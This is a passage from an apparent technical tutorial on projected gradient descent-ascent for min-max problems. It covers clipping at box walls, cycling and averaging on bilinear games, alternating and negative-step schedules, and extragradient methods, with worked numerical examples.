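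For projection to reliably put a variable exactly on its bound in finitely many steps, the outward push at the bound has to be strictly positive. *The rate of convergence of Bregman proximal methods* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2022) compares two problems with one variable x ≥ 0 and the solution at zero. If the slope is x, each step of size α < 1 multiplies x by 1 − α, so x approaches zero without reaching it. If the slope is x + 1, the update is x − α(x + 1), clipped at zero. Starting from x = 1 with α = 0.1, x is exactly zero after seven steps with slope x + 1, but still 0.48 with slope x.

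Clipping affects whether x can reach the wall at zero. Azizian and colleagues also study an update that multiplies x by exp(−α × slope), which keeps x positive without clipping. With slope x + 1, x approaches zero at a steady percentage rate but never reaches it. With slope x, the distance to the wall shrinks only like 1/(αt) after t steps.

Explicit bounds on the arrival time can be loose. Al-Homidan and colleagues prove one for projected gradient steps, but it requires a step size between L²/(2μ) and 1, which is possible only if L² < 2μ. For the slope x + 1 with step size 1/2 and start x = 1, their bound is 13 iterations, but the method needs only one.

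With noisy gradients, plain projected GDA can move a variable off a wall it has already reached, because the estimated slope may have the wrong sign. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, study a "lazy" variant that keeps an unclipped running total of the gradient steps and clips only the values the players use. If the total is −5 and the lower wall is at 0, a mistaken step of +3 raises the total to −2, so the variable stays at the wall. They prove that, even with noisy gradients, this variant reaches an equilibrium of this strict kind in finitely many steps with probability 1.

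### A drift that only the wall stops

The function (x − y)² on the unit square is an example where clipping helps least. The minimising player moves x towards y, while the maximising player moves y away from x. At (0.8, 0.5), the slope is 0.6 in x and −0.6 in y. With step size 0.1, both variables fall by 0.06, so their difference stays at 0.3 and the next step is the same.

| Step | x | y | Worst case for x |
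|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |

At step 9, the update would move y to −0.04, but clipping sets it to zero. From then on, y stays at zero and GDA reduces to gradient descent on x², which shrinks x by a fifth per step, so GDA converges to (0, 0).

As the previous section showed, this pair is game-stationary even though the maximising player could gain 1, so the minimising player's worst-case loss is higher than at the start. At step 5, the run passes through x = 1/2, the minimising player's best choice, but the gradients there do not distinguish it from other points.

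Without the box, both variables would fall by 0.06 per step forever, f would stay at 0.09, and the gradient would never shrink. The box's lower bounds therefore determine the limit. If both intervals ran from −5 to 1, the iterates would converge to (−5, −5) from the same starting point.

Small changes to the starting point can also reverse the outcome. Every pair with x = y is exactly stationary, but if the start moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.501, 0.5), the iterates end at (0, 0). Both variables first fall by 0.0002 per step for 2,500 steps, until y reaches 0. The slopes are only 0.002 in size during those steps, so a stopping rule with tolerance 0.01 would be met immediately, long before the iterates settle. The point (0, 0) is also sensitive to small changes, since both variables climb to 1 from (0, 0.001).

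### Loops of solutions on the boundary

Projecting onto a box can change the shape of the solution set. If f is quadratic, its partial derivatives are linear functions of position plus constants. Without constraints, the points where they all vanish, if there are any, therefore form a flat set such as a single point, a line or a plane. On a box, the solutions can form a closed loop.

Soleymani and colleagues construct such a loop from the function φ = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂ on the unit cube. The points where a player maximising φ has no first-order improvement are the centre of the cube and six of its twelve edges, which form a ring. On the edge from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), for example, the slopes in z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 0, z₁ − 1 and −z₁. The last two are never positive, so z₂ and z₃ stay at zero. To get a min-max problem, they add a second player who tries to copy the first. The objective,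 minimised over x and maximised over y, is −φ(x) − ‖x − y‖²/2. It is concave in y, and its game-stationary pairs are the pairs (z, z) with z on the ring or at the centre.

They then prove that no continuous update rule can leave all these pairs in place and bring every starting point close to the set within the same fixed number of steps. If such a rule existed, running it for long enough would map the whole cube into a thin tube around the ring and a small ball around the centre, while leaving each point of the ring in place. A ring inside a solid cube can be shrunk continuously to a point, so applying the rule at every stage would shrink the ring to a point within the tube, which is impossible. The theorem covers projected GDA, with or without momentum, and holds for small tolerances and for all quadratic games close enough to this one.

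This limits what a proof can establish more than what a run can achieve. Projected gradient ascent on φ alone approaches stationary points from every start, because φ keeps rising. But a run that starts close to the centre can take arbitrarily long to move away from it, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every start. The theorem also does not cover randomised methods or methods that aim for one selected solution.

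### Product and coupled constraints

A box is a product constraint, meaning that each player's allowed set doesn't depend on the other player's choice. Projecting the pair (x, y) is therefore the same as projecting x and y separately. With coupled constraints, each player's allowed set depends on the other's choice, so "projection" can mean either projecting the pair onto the joint feasible set or projecting each variable onto the set allowed by the other's current value.

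Suppose that x and y lie in [0, 1] and must also satisfy x + y ≤ 1. Let f = y − x, so both players want to raise their own variable. A step of 0.2 from (0.5, 0.4) gives (0.7, 0.6) before projection.

- Daskalakis and colleagues define an "unsafe" map, in which each player projects onto the choices allowed by the other's current position. The minimising player sees y = 0.4 and stops at 0.6, and the maximising player sees x = 0.5 and stops at 0.5. The new pair (0.6, 0.5) violates the constraint, which is why the map is called unsafe.
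- Their "safe" map projects the proposed pair jointly onto the allowed set. This takes 0.15 off each variable and gives (0.55, 0.45).

The two maps are identical on a box, but on other domains they can also have different fixed points. Every fixed point of the safe map is a fixed point of the unsafe one. If f = y − 2x, however, the unsafe map leaves every pair with x + y = 1 in place, because neither player can raise its own variable while the other's stays fixed. The safe map moves these pairs along the line toward larger x, because f is steeper in x, and stops only at (1, 0). Daskalakis and colleagues nevertheless show that finding a fixed point of one map is computationally equivalent to finding a fixed point of the other.

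*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general case, in which each player has a separate constraint that can depend on the other's choice. For example, one player may have to copy the other, who can choose any point in the hypercube. Under a shared convex constraint, such as x + y ≤ 1, convex-concave problems remain efficiently solvable. The paper proves that with separate constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the objective is linear in each player's variables, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. For nonconvex-nonconcave objectives, finding a game-stationary point is PPAD-hard even under product constraints.

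Coupled constraints arise when players share a resource, such as a limited power supply. In machine learning, product constraints are the natural case. In adversarial training, for example, the attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed small amount whatever the classifier's weights are, and any limits on the weights do not depend on the attack. Each player can therefore clip its own variables without knowing the other's gradient. The safe map for a coupled set would need both gradients for every projection.

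### Rotation around a saddle point inside the box

The function x + y + xy/2 is the penalty game in disguise. It equals (x + 2)(y + 2)/2 − 2, so both slopes vanish at (−2, −2), and without constraints GDA spirals outwards around that point. The run on the unit square ended at a corner only because the centre of the rotation lay outside the box. Moving the box changes the outcome:

| Interval for x | Interval for y | Position of (−2, −2) | Projected GDA |
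|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | outside both intervals | moves directly to the corner (0, 1) |
| [−3, −1] | [0, 1] | outside the interval for y only | reaches the corner (−3, 0), and y may rise before it falls |
| [−3, −1] | [−3, −1] | at the centre of the box | keeps circling unless it starts at the centre |

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) finds the same pattern on the unit square, where gradient play converges to a corner when the centre lies outside the square.

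When the centre is inside the box, clipping cannot stop the rotation, as the run of the penalty game showed. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) shows that in the continuous-time version of that game, projection shrinks any wider orbit to the circle of radius 1, which just touches the walls, and the motion then stays on that circle. With a fixed step size, even an orbit that starts well inside the box grows until it hits the walls. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) studies a gradient method of this kind in games with two actions per player and an interior equilibrium, and proves that after some point at least one player is always at an end of its interval.

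## Convex-concave problems, cycling and averaging

Convex-concave problems on a box always have a saddle point, and every exactly game-stationary pair is one. But simultaneous GDA with a fixed step size fails to converge even on f = xy, the function behind the penalty game. Its iterates circle the saddle point at a distance, while their average moves towards it. Both players use the same step size η in this section unless stated otherwise.

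### The outward spiral

At a point (x, y), the GDA direction for f = xy is (−y, x). This arrow is as long as the line from the centre to (x, y) and at right angles to it, so every step goes off along a tangent and ends farther out. By Pythagoras, a point at distance r moves to distance r√(1 + η²):

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and a full turn takes about 63 steps. A run from (0.1, 0) reaches distance 1 after 463 steps, during its eighth turn. With smaller steps, the distance still grows, but more slowly. It increases tenfold in about 4.6/η² steps, which is roughly 46,000 for η = 0.01.

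Giving the players different step sizes α and β doesn't help either. The quantity x²/α + y²/β grows by a factor of exactly 1 + αβ per step, so the spiral follows ellipses instead of circles. Shugart and Altschuler point out that, even if the step sizes change during the run, each step multiplies every area in the plane by 1 + αₜβₜ. With positive step sizes, a disc of starting points can therefore never shrink to the centre. They propose using some negative step sizes, which the next section covers.

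Among convex-concave functions with the same smoothness constant, xy is also the worst case for this kind of expansion. Let F(z) = (∇ₓf(z), −∇ᵧf(z)) as before. If f is convex-concave, then (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0 for any two pairs z and z′. Expanding the square of the distance between the two pairs after one step gives

‖z₊ − z′₊‖² ≤ (1 + η²L²) ‖z − z′‖²,

and xy, for which L = 1, attains the bound. *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) includes a bound of this kind. The expansion is mild if the steps are small. With η = 1/(L√T), the squared distance between two runs grows by a factor of less than e over T steps, so runs that start close together end at most 1.65 times as far apart. Clipping can't make this worse.

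### Cycling inside the box

When x and y are confined to [−1, 1], the distance from the centre never falls below 1 after an iterate reaches the boundary. A step that clips a coordinate leaves it at 1 or −1, so the distance is at least 1. A step that clips nothing increases the distance. The duality gap for this game is |x| + |y|, which is never smaller than the distance from the centre, so the gap also stays at 1 or more.

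In the run from (0.1, 0) with η = 0.1, clipping first changes the iterate at step 471. After that, the iterate circles the origin about once every 64 steps, staying between the unit circle and the walls of the box, and the gap oscillates between 1 and about 1.5. The gap started at 0.1, so GDA has made both players' strategies much easier to exploit.

### Why the points cancel

The same rotation makes the points cancel when we average them. While the run stays inside the box, each step changes x by −ηy and y by ηx. Adding up T steps gives the averages x̄ and ȳ of the first T points:

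ȳ = (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT) and x̄ = (y_T − y₀)/(ηT).

The average therefore depends only on the run's starting and current points, divided by ηT. The following numbers are for the run from (0.1, 0) with η = 0.1.

| Steps T | Gap at the current point | Gap at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 0.47 | 0.017 |
| 463 | 1.39 | 0.032 |

Without the box, the average would eventually fail too, because the current point moves away exponentially fast and dividing by T does not offset this. After 2,000 steps, the average would be about 10 from the centre. The box stops the growth, but the formula no longer holds when a step is clipped, because x then moves by less than ηy. A proof that covers clipping therefore has to start from an inequality.

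### The average-iterate guarantee

The previous section derived an inequality from the fact that clipping never takes a point farther from any point w of the box. Over T steps,

2η Σ F(zₜ)·(zₜ − w) ≤ D² + Tη²G²,

where D is the length of the box's longest diagonal and G is the largest size of the gradient on the box. This holds for every smooth f. Convexity and concavity turn it into a bound on the duality gap.

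Write w = (u, v). Since f is concave in y, its tangent at yₜ lies above it, so f(xₜ, v) ≤ f(xₜ, yₜ) + ∇ᵧf(zₜ)·(v − yₜ). Since f is convex in x, its tangent at xₜ lies below it, so f(u, yₜ) ≥ f(xₜ, yₜ) + ∇ₓf(zₜ)·(u − xₜ). Subtracting the second from the first gives

f(xₜ, v) − f(u, yₜ) ≤ F(zₜ)·(zₜ − w).

Next, average both sides over the T steps. Convexity in x means that f(x̄, v) is at most the average of the f(xₜ, v), and concavity in y means that f(u, ȳ) is at least the average of the f(u, yₜ). Therefore

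f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ) ≤ (1/T) Σ F(zₜ)·(zₜ − w) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The right-hand side does not depend on u or v. Choosing the v that makes the left-hand side largest, and the u that does the same, turns the left-hand side into the duality gap of the average:

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The first term is the error due to the starting point, and it falls as the step size η or the number of steps T grows. The second is the error due to overshooting, and it falls only as η shrinks. Choosing η = D/(G√T) minimizes their sum and gives a gap of at most DG/√T.

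For f(x, y) = xy on [−1, 1]², D² = 8 and G² = 2, so the bound is 4/(ηT) + η. Setting η = 2/√T makes it 4/√T, which is 0.04 for T = 10,000 and η = 0.02. Over those steps, the iterates themselves move from (0.1, 0) out to a distance of 0.74 from the saddle point at the origin. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 160,000 steps, and each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many.

The step size in this guarantee depends on T, so the user has to fix the length of the run in advance. Step sizes that shrink during the run avoid this, and Lin and colleagues list the resulting count of O(ε⁻²) steps among the main conclusions of the older literature. The average then needs weights, so *Tutorial on Mirror Descent* (Nemirovski, 2012) weights each point by its step size and shows that the corresponding weighted sum bounds the duality gap of the weighted average. The proof uses smoothness only to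 bound the gradient, so it also works for functions with kinks. *Subgradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems* (Nedić and Ozdaglar, 2009) analyses such functions and bounds the error after each iteration, motivated by decentralised network protocols.

### Fixed step sizes and regret

With a fixed η, the bound never falls below ηG²/2 as T grows. The average does better for a related method. Game theorists describe such results in terms of regret, the extra amount a player would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. In a game like the penalty kick, the duality gap of the average equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T, so if that sum grows like √T, the gap shrinks like 1/√T.

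*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves regret of order √T for every fixed step size in two-action games with an interior equilibrium. Its method is a lazy one, which clips the players' strategies but not the running totals of their payoffs. The running totals spiral outwards, and the proof counts laps:

- Each lap raises a measure of the totals' size by a roughly constant amount.
- The number of steps in a lap is proportional to that size, because the players spend longer and longer at the corners. After T steps they have therefore completed only about √T laps.
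- Regret builds up only while a player is changing strategy, which happens in a bounded number of steps per lap.

The rate cannot be improved for this method, because on matching pennies (in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ) with η = 1 the regret grows like √T. The lap count does not carry over to GDA that clips at every step, because clipping discards whatever lies outside the box and the laps therefore keep the same length, as in the 64-step cycle above.

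Larger games are harder to analyse. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the boundary result to gradient descent on generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors. Once the running totals are large enough, every later strategy lies on the boundary. The paper leaves open whether regret is of order √T for every constant step size.

The evidence that 1/√T is the best possible rate for the average iterate of simultaneous GDA with clipping is numerical. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) search numerically, for a given T and η, for the payoff matrix, convex sets and starting point that make the gap of the average as large as possible. They then search for the η that minimises this worst-case gap. Their results suggest that simultaneous GDA is limited to 1/√T, while alternating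 GDA, in which the players take turns, may reach 1/T.

### A lower bound from x²y/2

Zheng, So and Li (2025), in *Doubly Smoothed Optimistic Gradients*, state that for GDA with a step size of order 1/√T, there is a smooth convex-concave problem on which no visited point has a duality gap of ε or less unless T is at least of order 1/ε².

The problem is f(x, y) = x²y/2, with x unrestricted and y between 0 and 1. The saddle points are the pairs with x = 0. The maximising player's best reply is y = 1 and the minimising player's is x = 0, so the gap at (x, y) is x²/2. One step of GDA with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηy, which is at least 1 − η. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at least (1 − η)², and for small η, reducing the gap from g to ε takes at least about ln(g/ε)/(2η) steps.

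This argument shows that small steps make slow progress, but not that order 1/ε² steps are needed. The proof starts the run at x = √(2ε), where the gap is already ε, so no steps are needed. Starting farther away fixes this, but the count is still of order 1/η, apart from a logarithm. For example, with ε = η = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000. From (1, 1), clipping holds y at 1, x shrinks by 1% per step, and the gap reaches 0.01 after 195 steps. Starting from (0.2, 0) takes longer because x hardly moves until y has grown, but still only about 620 steps. When η is of order ε, the worst starting points for this function need on the order of 1/ε^1.5 steps.

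The bound also does not cover larger steps. With η = 1, for example, GDA moves from (1, 1) to the saddle point (0, 1) in one step. The bound applies only to the points GDA visits, so it does not limit their average.

For the visited points, the objective xy gives a much stronger lower bound than 1/ε² steps. With any fixed step size, a run that starts at distance 0.1 from the centre of the square never visits a point with a gap below 0.1, however long it continues. The 1/√T guarantee applies only to the average of the visited points. Methods that correct the gradient before each step need only O(1/ε) steps on smooth convex-concave problems, a rate that Zheng and colleagues describe as optimal.

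### Strong convexity and strong concavity

If f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, both with constant μ, the last iterate converges and no averaging is necessary. Strong convexity and concavity improve the inequality for two pairs to (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ μ‖z − z′‖². Expanding the square as before then gives

‖z₊ − z′₊‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) ‖z − z′‖².

The term −2ημ is the pull towards the saddle point and η²L² is the outward push of the spiral. Their sum is smallest at η = μ/L², where the factor is 1 − μ²/L² = 1 − 1/κ². Taking z′ to be the saddle point, and using the fact that clipping preserves contraction, we get

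‖zₜ − z\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ²)ᵗ ‖z₀ − z\*‖².

For κ = 10, the squared distance shrinks by one per cent per step, so reducing it by a factor of a million takes about 1,375 steps. Gradient descent with its best step size takes about 35 steps to achieve the same reduction on a single-player function with the same condition number.

The function f = μx²/2 + bxy − μy²/2, for which L² = μ² + b², shows that this large difference is real. One step of GDA multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by exactly 1 − 2ημ + η²L², so no fixed step size makes this factor smaller than 1 − 1/κ². With μ = 1 and b = 9.95, κ is about 10, and GDA converges only if η is below 0.02. Gradient descent on a minimisation problem with L = 10 converges for η below 0.2. A step size that worked for minimisation could therefore make GDA spiral out to the boundary of the box.

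In this example, all the difficulty comes from the product term. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, separate the causes by using three condition numbers. Two of them, κₓ and κᵧ, compare the largest and smallest curvature within each player's own variables. The third is κₓᵧ = Lₓᵧ/√(μₓμᵧ), where Lₓᵧ measures how strongly one player's choice affects the other's slope. They prove that simultaneous GDA without constraints needs a number of steps of order

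(κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ²) log(1/ε),

and they construct a function of six variables on which no pair of constant step sizes beats this order. Only the interaction between the players enters as a square. If κₓ = κᵧ = 100 and κₓᵧ = 10, the expression in brackets is 300, whereas the older bound with a single condition number would give 10,000.

Zamani, Abbaszadehpeivasti and de Klerk (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of the Gradient Descent-Ascent Method...*, find the exact worst-case factor by which a single step shrinks the distance to the saddle point when both players have the same smoothness constant. In their experiments, several steps shrink the distance by more than applying this factor repeatedly would predict, at least for some step sizes. Evidently, a step from a worst-case point need not land on another worst-case point.

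They also show what happens if only one player has a strongly curved objective. In their example the saddle point is unique, but for any step size there are starting points arbitrarily close to it from which the next step gets no closer. The simpler function f = xy − y²/2 behaves the same way. With step size η, a step from (1, 0) leaves x at 1, because the slope in x is 0, and moves y to η, so the distance to the saddle point grows. Over many steps with η = 0.5, however, the distance shrinks by about 13 per cent per step on average, because the maximising player's curvature damps the rotation for both players.

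Users can also add curvature to make the last iterate converge. With η = 0.1 on xy, the squared distance from the centre grows by one per cent per step. Adding x²/20 − y²/20 gives μ = 0.1, and with almost the same step size the squared distance shrinks by one per cent per step. The added terms leave the saddle point of xy where it is, but for other functions they usually move it. For any convex-concave f on the square from −1 to 1, adding δx²/2 − δy²/2 produces a saddle point whose gap under the original f is at most δ. High accuracy therefore requires a small δ, and the number of steps grows like 1/δ², up to a logarithmic factor, which is no better than the rate for averages.

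### Averaging strategies and averaging weights

Suppose a kicker in the penalty game has recorded the mixture from each of 10,000 rounds. Picking one round at random and playing its mixture has the same effect as playing the average mixture, because the chance of a goal is linear in each player's probabilities. Nan and colleagues call no-regret learning the main method for solving extremely large games, and note that the poker programs that beat the best humans used it.

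Averaging can fail for the weights of a neural network. For example, suppose a network outputs a·tanh(bs) for an input s, where tanh is an S-shaped function with tanh(−s) = −tanh(s). The weights (a, b) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2) give the same output for every input, but their average is (0, 0), which always gives zero. The averaged network would be useless even if both original networks imitated the data well.

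The proof uses convexity in x twice, to put the tangent below the function and to make the value at the average no larger than the average value. Without convexity, a user could avoid relying on the second property by storing every network and picking one at random each time. But the tangent inequality would still fail, so the small sum in the projection inequality would not bound how much either player could gain.

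Averaging nevertheless seems to help in practice. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* cites experiments in which time-averaging worked well for a wide range of GAN architectures. The 1/√T guarantee cannot explain this, because it requires f to be convex-concave. One possible reason is that the weights being averaged are close together, and over short distances a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights.

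## Alternating, negative and corrected steps

Simultaneous GDA spirals away from the saddle point of f = xy, but small changes to the update can stop the spiral or turn it inwards.

### Taking turns

On xy, alternating GDA, in which the minimising player moves first, becomes

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx′.

The quantity E = x² + y² − ηxy never changes. Since y′ − ηx′ = y and x = x′ + ηy,

E′ = x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y = x′(x′ + ηy) + y² = x′x + y² = E.

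For η below 2, the points with a given value of E form an ellipse, so the iterates circle the centre without converging to it or diverging. From (0.1, 0) with η = 0.1, the distance from the centre stays between 0.097 and 0.103. Simultaneous GDA took 463 steps to reach distance 1 from the same start.

The averages improve as a result. The average of y is still (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT), but now x_T cannot grow. In this run, the duality gap of the average is at most about 3/T.

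Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove that the iterates cycle in this way for every unconstrained bilinear game, provided the step sizes are not too large. They also show that a player who takes turns has bounded regret, whatever the opponent does. Each yₜ meets both xₜ and xₜ₊₁, so the minimising player's loss from it is yₜ(xₜ + xₜ₊₁), which equals (xₜ² − xₜ₊₁²)/η. Adding up the losses leaves only the first and last points, and the regret against any fixed strategy u is

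[(x₀ − u)² − (x_T − u)²]/η ≤ (x₀ − u)²/η.

### Taking turns with constraints

On the square [−1, 1]² with η below 2, every clip lowers E. From (1, 0.5) with η = 1/2, E starts at 1. On the second round, clipping moves y from 1.03 to 1 and E falls to 0.94. The resulting ellipse extends only 0.002 beyond the square. Clipping cannot lower E below 1 − η²/4, which is 0.9375 here, because a clip leaves one coordinate at 1 or −1, where E is at least that large. So the last iterate still doesn't converge.

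Nan and colleagues observed the same two phases in rock-paper-scissors: the orbit first rubs against the boundary and loses energy, then cycles inside without touching it. In October 2025 they turned this into the first proof that alternation improves the rate of GDA in a constrained problem. The conditions are narrow:

- The objective is bilinear, and each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions.
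- Some equilibrium is interior, meaning that both players use every action with positive probability.
- The step size is at most p/‖A‖, where p is the smallest probability in that equilibrium and ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix.

The duality gap of the average is then at most (9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT). The penalty game meets the conditions with ‖A‖ = 1 and p = 1/2, so with η = 1/2 the gap in the chance of a goal is at most 22/T.

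For large games, this guarantee improves on the older one for the average of simultaneous GDA only when T is large. With 100 actions per player, p is at most 0.01, so the bound is at least 904/T when ‖A‖ = 1. The older bound is about 2.8/√T, which is smaller until T reaches roughly 100,000.

If no equilibrium is interior, E can rise on some steps and the proof fails. For this case, Nan and colleagues prove a 1/T rate only for runs that start close enough to an equilibrium. How close they must start depends on the game, although the step size no longer does.

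For bilinear problems on general convex sets, including boxes with many variables, the evidence for a 1/T rate is the computer search in the previous section, which covers runs of 5 to 50 steps. Nan and colleagues tried to extract a proof from the search but found its structure too intricate. They also ran alternating and simultaneous GDA for a million steps with η = 0.01 on random games with up to 60 and 120 actions. The gap of the alternating average shrank like 1/T, while simultaneous GDA did not converge.

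### Using a point beyond the other player's move

Suppose the maximising player computes its gradient at x + γ(x′ − x). Setting γ = 0 gives simultaneous GDA and γ = 1 gives alternating GDA. On xy, one round multiplies areas by

1 + (1 − γ)η².

Any γ above 1 therefore makes areas shrink. With γ = 2 and η below 1, the iterates spiral into the centre, and in the long run each round multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 − η².

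Lee and colleagues call the general method Alex-GDA, for alternating-extrapolation GDA. A similar parameter, δ, sets the point at which the minimising player evaluates its gradient. They prove that, with suitable step sizes, Alex-GDA converges on unconstrained bilinear problems exactly when γ + δ > 2.

They also compare the methods on unconstrained problems that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. The table gives the factor multiplying log(1/ε) in each theorem and its value when κₓ, κᵧ and κₓᵧ all equal 100. The last column gives the average number of gradient computations in their experiment on random quadratic games with these condition numbers and 100 variables per player.

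| Method | Bracket | Value | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ² | 10,200 | 104,221 |
| Alternating GDA | κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ) | 2,200 | 568 |
| Alex-GDA | κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ | 300 | 139 |

The brackets leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful. For alternating GDA, the bracket is an upper bound, and the experiment suggests it is pessimistic. Lee and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both Alex-GDA and simultaneous GDA.

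### Backward steps

Negative step sizes can make GDA converge on xy without any other change to the update. In the schedule of Shugart and Altschuler, which they call "slingshot", the minimising player first takes a normal step of size h while the maximising player steps backwards:

x₁ = x − hy, y₁ = y − hx.

Then the players swap roles:

x₂ = x₁ + hy₁ = x − hy + hy − h²x = (1 − h²)x,

y₂ = y₁ + hx₁ = y − hx + hx − h²y = (1 − h²)y.

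The forward and backward moves cancel, except for a small move straight towards the centre. From (1, 0.5) with h = 1/2, the first step leads to (0.75, 0) and the second to (0.75, 0.375), which is three quarters of the starting point. Together, the two steps equal one gradient descent step of size h² on ‖∇f‖²/2, which is (x² + y²)/2 here.

For a general bilinear problem, let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared nonzero singular value of the payoff matrix. With h varying between pairs, the method needs on the order of √κ log(1/ε) steps, and Shugart and Altschuler prove that no first-order method can do better. For convex-concave quadratics, the last iterate after N steps has a gradient of length at most LR/(N + 1), where R is the starting distance from a saddle point, and this bound is also the best possible.

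Exact cancellation fails when the slope is constant. If f = x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 elsewhere, a player at x = 5 steps forward by h, then back by h, and keeps returning to 5. For general convex-concave functions, Shugart and Altschuler therefore toss a coin before each pair of steps to assign the players' roles. One player takes a forward step and then rests, while the other takes a backward step and then a forward one. For f = xy, each pair multiplies the expected squared distance to the saddle point by 1 − h²/2 + h⁴/2.

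They prove that, for any smooth convex-concave f with a saddle point and no constraints, and any h below 1/(3L), the expected squared gradient length, averaged over T pairs, is at most

2R²/(h²(1 − 3Lh)T).

This guarantee holds for a randomly chosen point or the best one, and the analysis does not settle whether it holds for the last iterate. With L = R = 1 and the best h, which is 2/9, the bound is 121.5/T, so guaranteeing a root-mean-square gradient length of 0.01 takes about 1.2 million pairs. If f is also strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the last iterate converges in on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, where κ = L/μ, while simultaneous GDA with equal positive steps needs on the order of κ² log(1/ε).

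### Clipping a backward step

These theorems do not cover projection, and Shugart and Altschuler list constrained domains among their open questions. The effect of clipping depends on where the saddle point is.

Clipping does not prevent convergence on the penalty square. Before clipping, the first step of a pair multiplies x + y by 1 − h and x − y by 1 + h, and the second step swaps these factors. Clipping both coordinates to [−1, 1] never increases |x + y| or |x − y|, so for h below 1 each pair of steps still multiplies both by at most 1 − h².

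Now let both x and y lie in [1, 2]. The saddle point of xy is the corner (1, 2), and ordinary projected GDA with step size 0.2 reaches it within five steps. The exactly cancelling schedule with h = 0.2 leaves it even when it starts there:

| Pairs completed | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.86 |
| 16 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When x is at the boundary of the box, clipping cancels its forward step but not the backward step that follows. From pair 16 on, the iterates alternate between (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.2), where the duality gap is at least 1. The pair of steps still reduces the length of the gradient, which is smallest in this box at (1, 1), but on a box a small gradient does not guarantee a small duality gap.

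The coin-toss schedule does better here. It leaves the saddle point (1, 2) in place, because the player who steps back from a wall returns to it on the next step. It also reaches that corner from everywhere else in the box with probability 1. This single example doesn't establish a general result for box constraints.

### Extragradient and optimistic GDA

The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from the original point. Let z = (x, y) and F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) as before, and let P be the projection. One step is

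w = P(z − ηF(z)), z′ = P(z − ηF(w)).

On xy without constraints, the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the step leads to

x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy, y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The terms with η² move the point towards the centre, and they arise because the arrow at the trial point has rotated inwards. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the centre by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1.

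Extragradient needs two queries per step. Optimistic GDA saves one by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point:

wₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ − ηF(wₜ)), zₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ − ηF(wₜ₊₁)).

With η = 0.1 on xy, both methods shrink the squared distance to the saddle point by about 1% per step, while simultaneous GDA increases it by about 1%.

The last iterates of both methods converge on every smooth convex-concave problem that has a saddle point. Without constraints, the proof for extragradient is short. Let F, F_w and F′ be the values at z, w and z′, and let η be at most 1/L. Convexity-concavity gives (F′ − F)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0, and z′ − z = −ηF_w, so (F′ − F)·F_w ≤ 0. Smoothness gives ‖F_w − F′‖ ≤ L‖w − z′‖ = ηL‖F_w − F‖ ≤ ‖F_w − F‖. Squaring and expanding,

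‖F′‖² ≤ ‖F‖² + 2F_w·(F′ − F) ≤ ‖F‖².

The gradient's length therefore never increases. An older argument shows that at least one of the first T points has a gradient of order 1/√T, so the last one does too.

With constraints, the gradient need not vanish at the solution. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, replace its length with the "tangent residual", which ignores any part of the gradient step that the walls block. On a box, it is the strict game-stationarity score from earlier. They found by computer search, and then verified by hand-sized algebra, that extragradient never increases this score, whereas the duality gap and the fixed-point residual can rise from one step to the next. For any closed convex set and η below 1/L, the last iterate satisfies

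tangent residual ≤ 3R/(η√(1 − η²L²)·√T).

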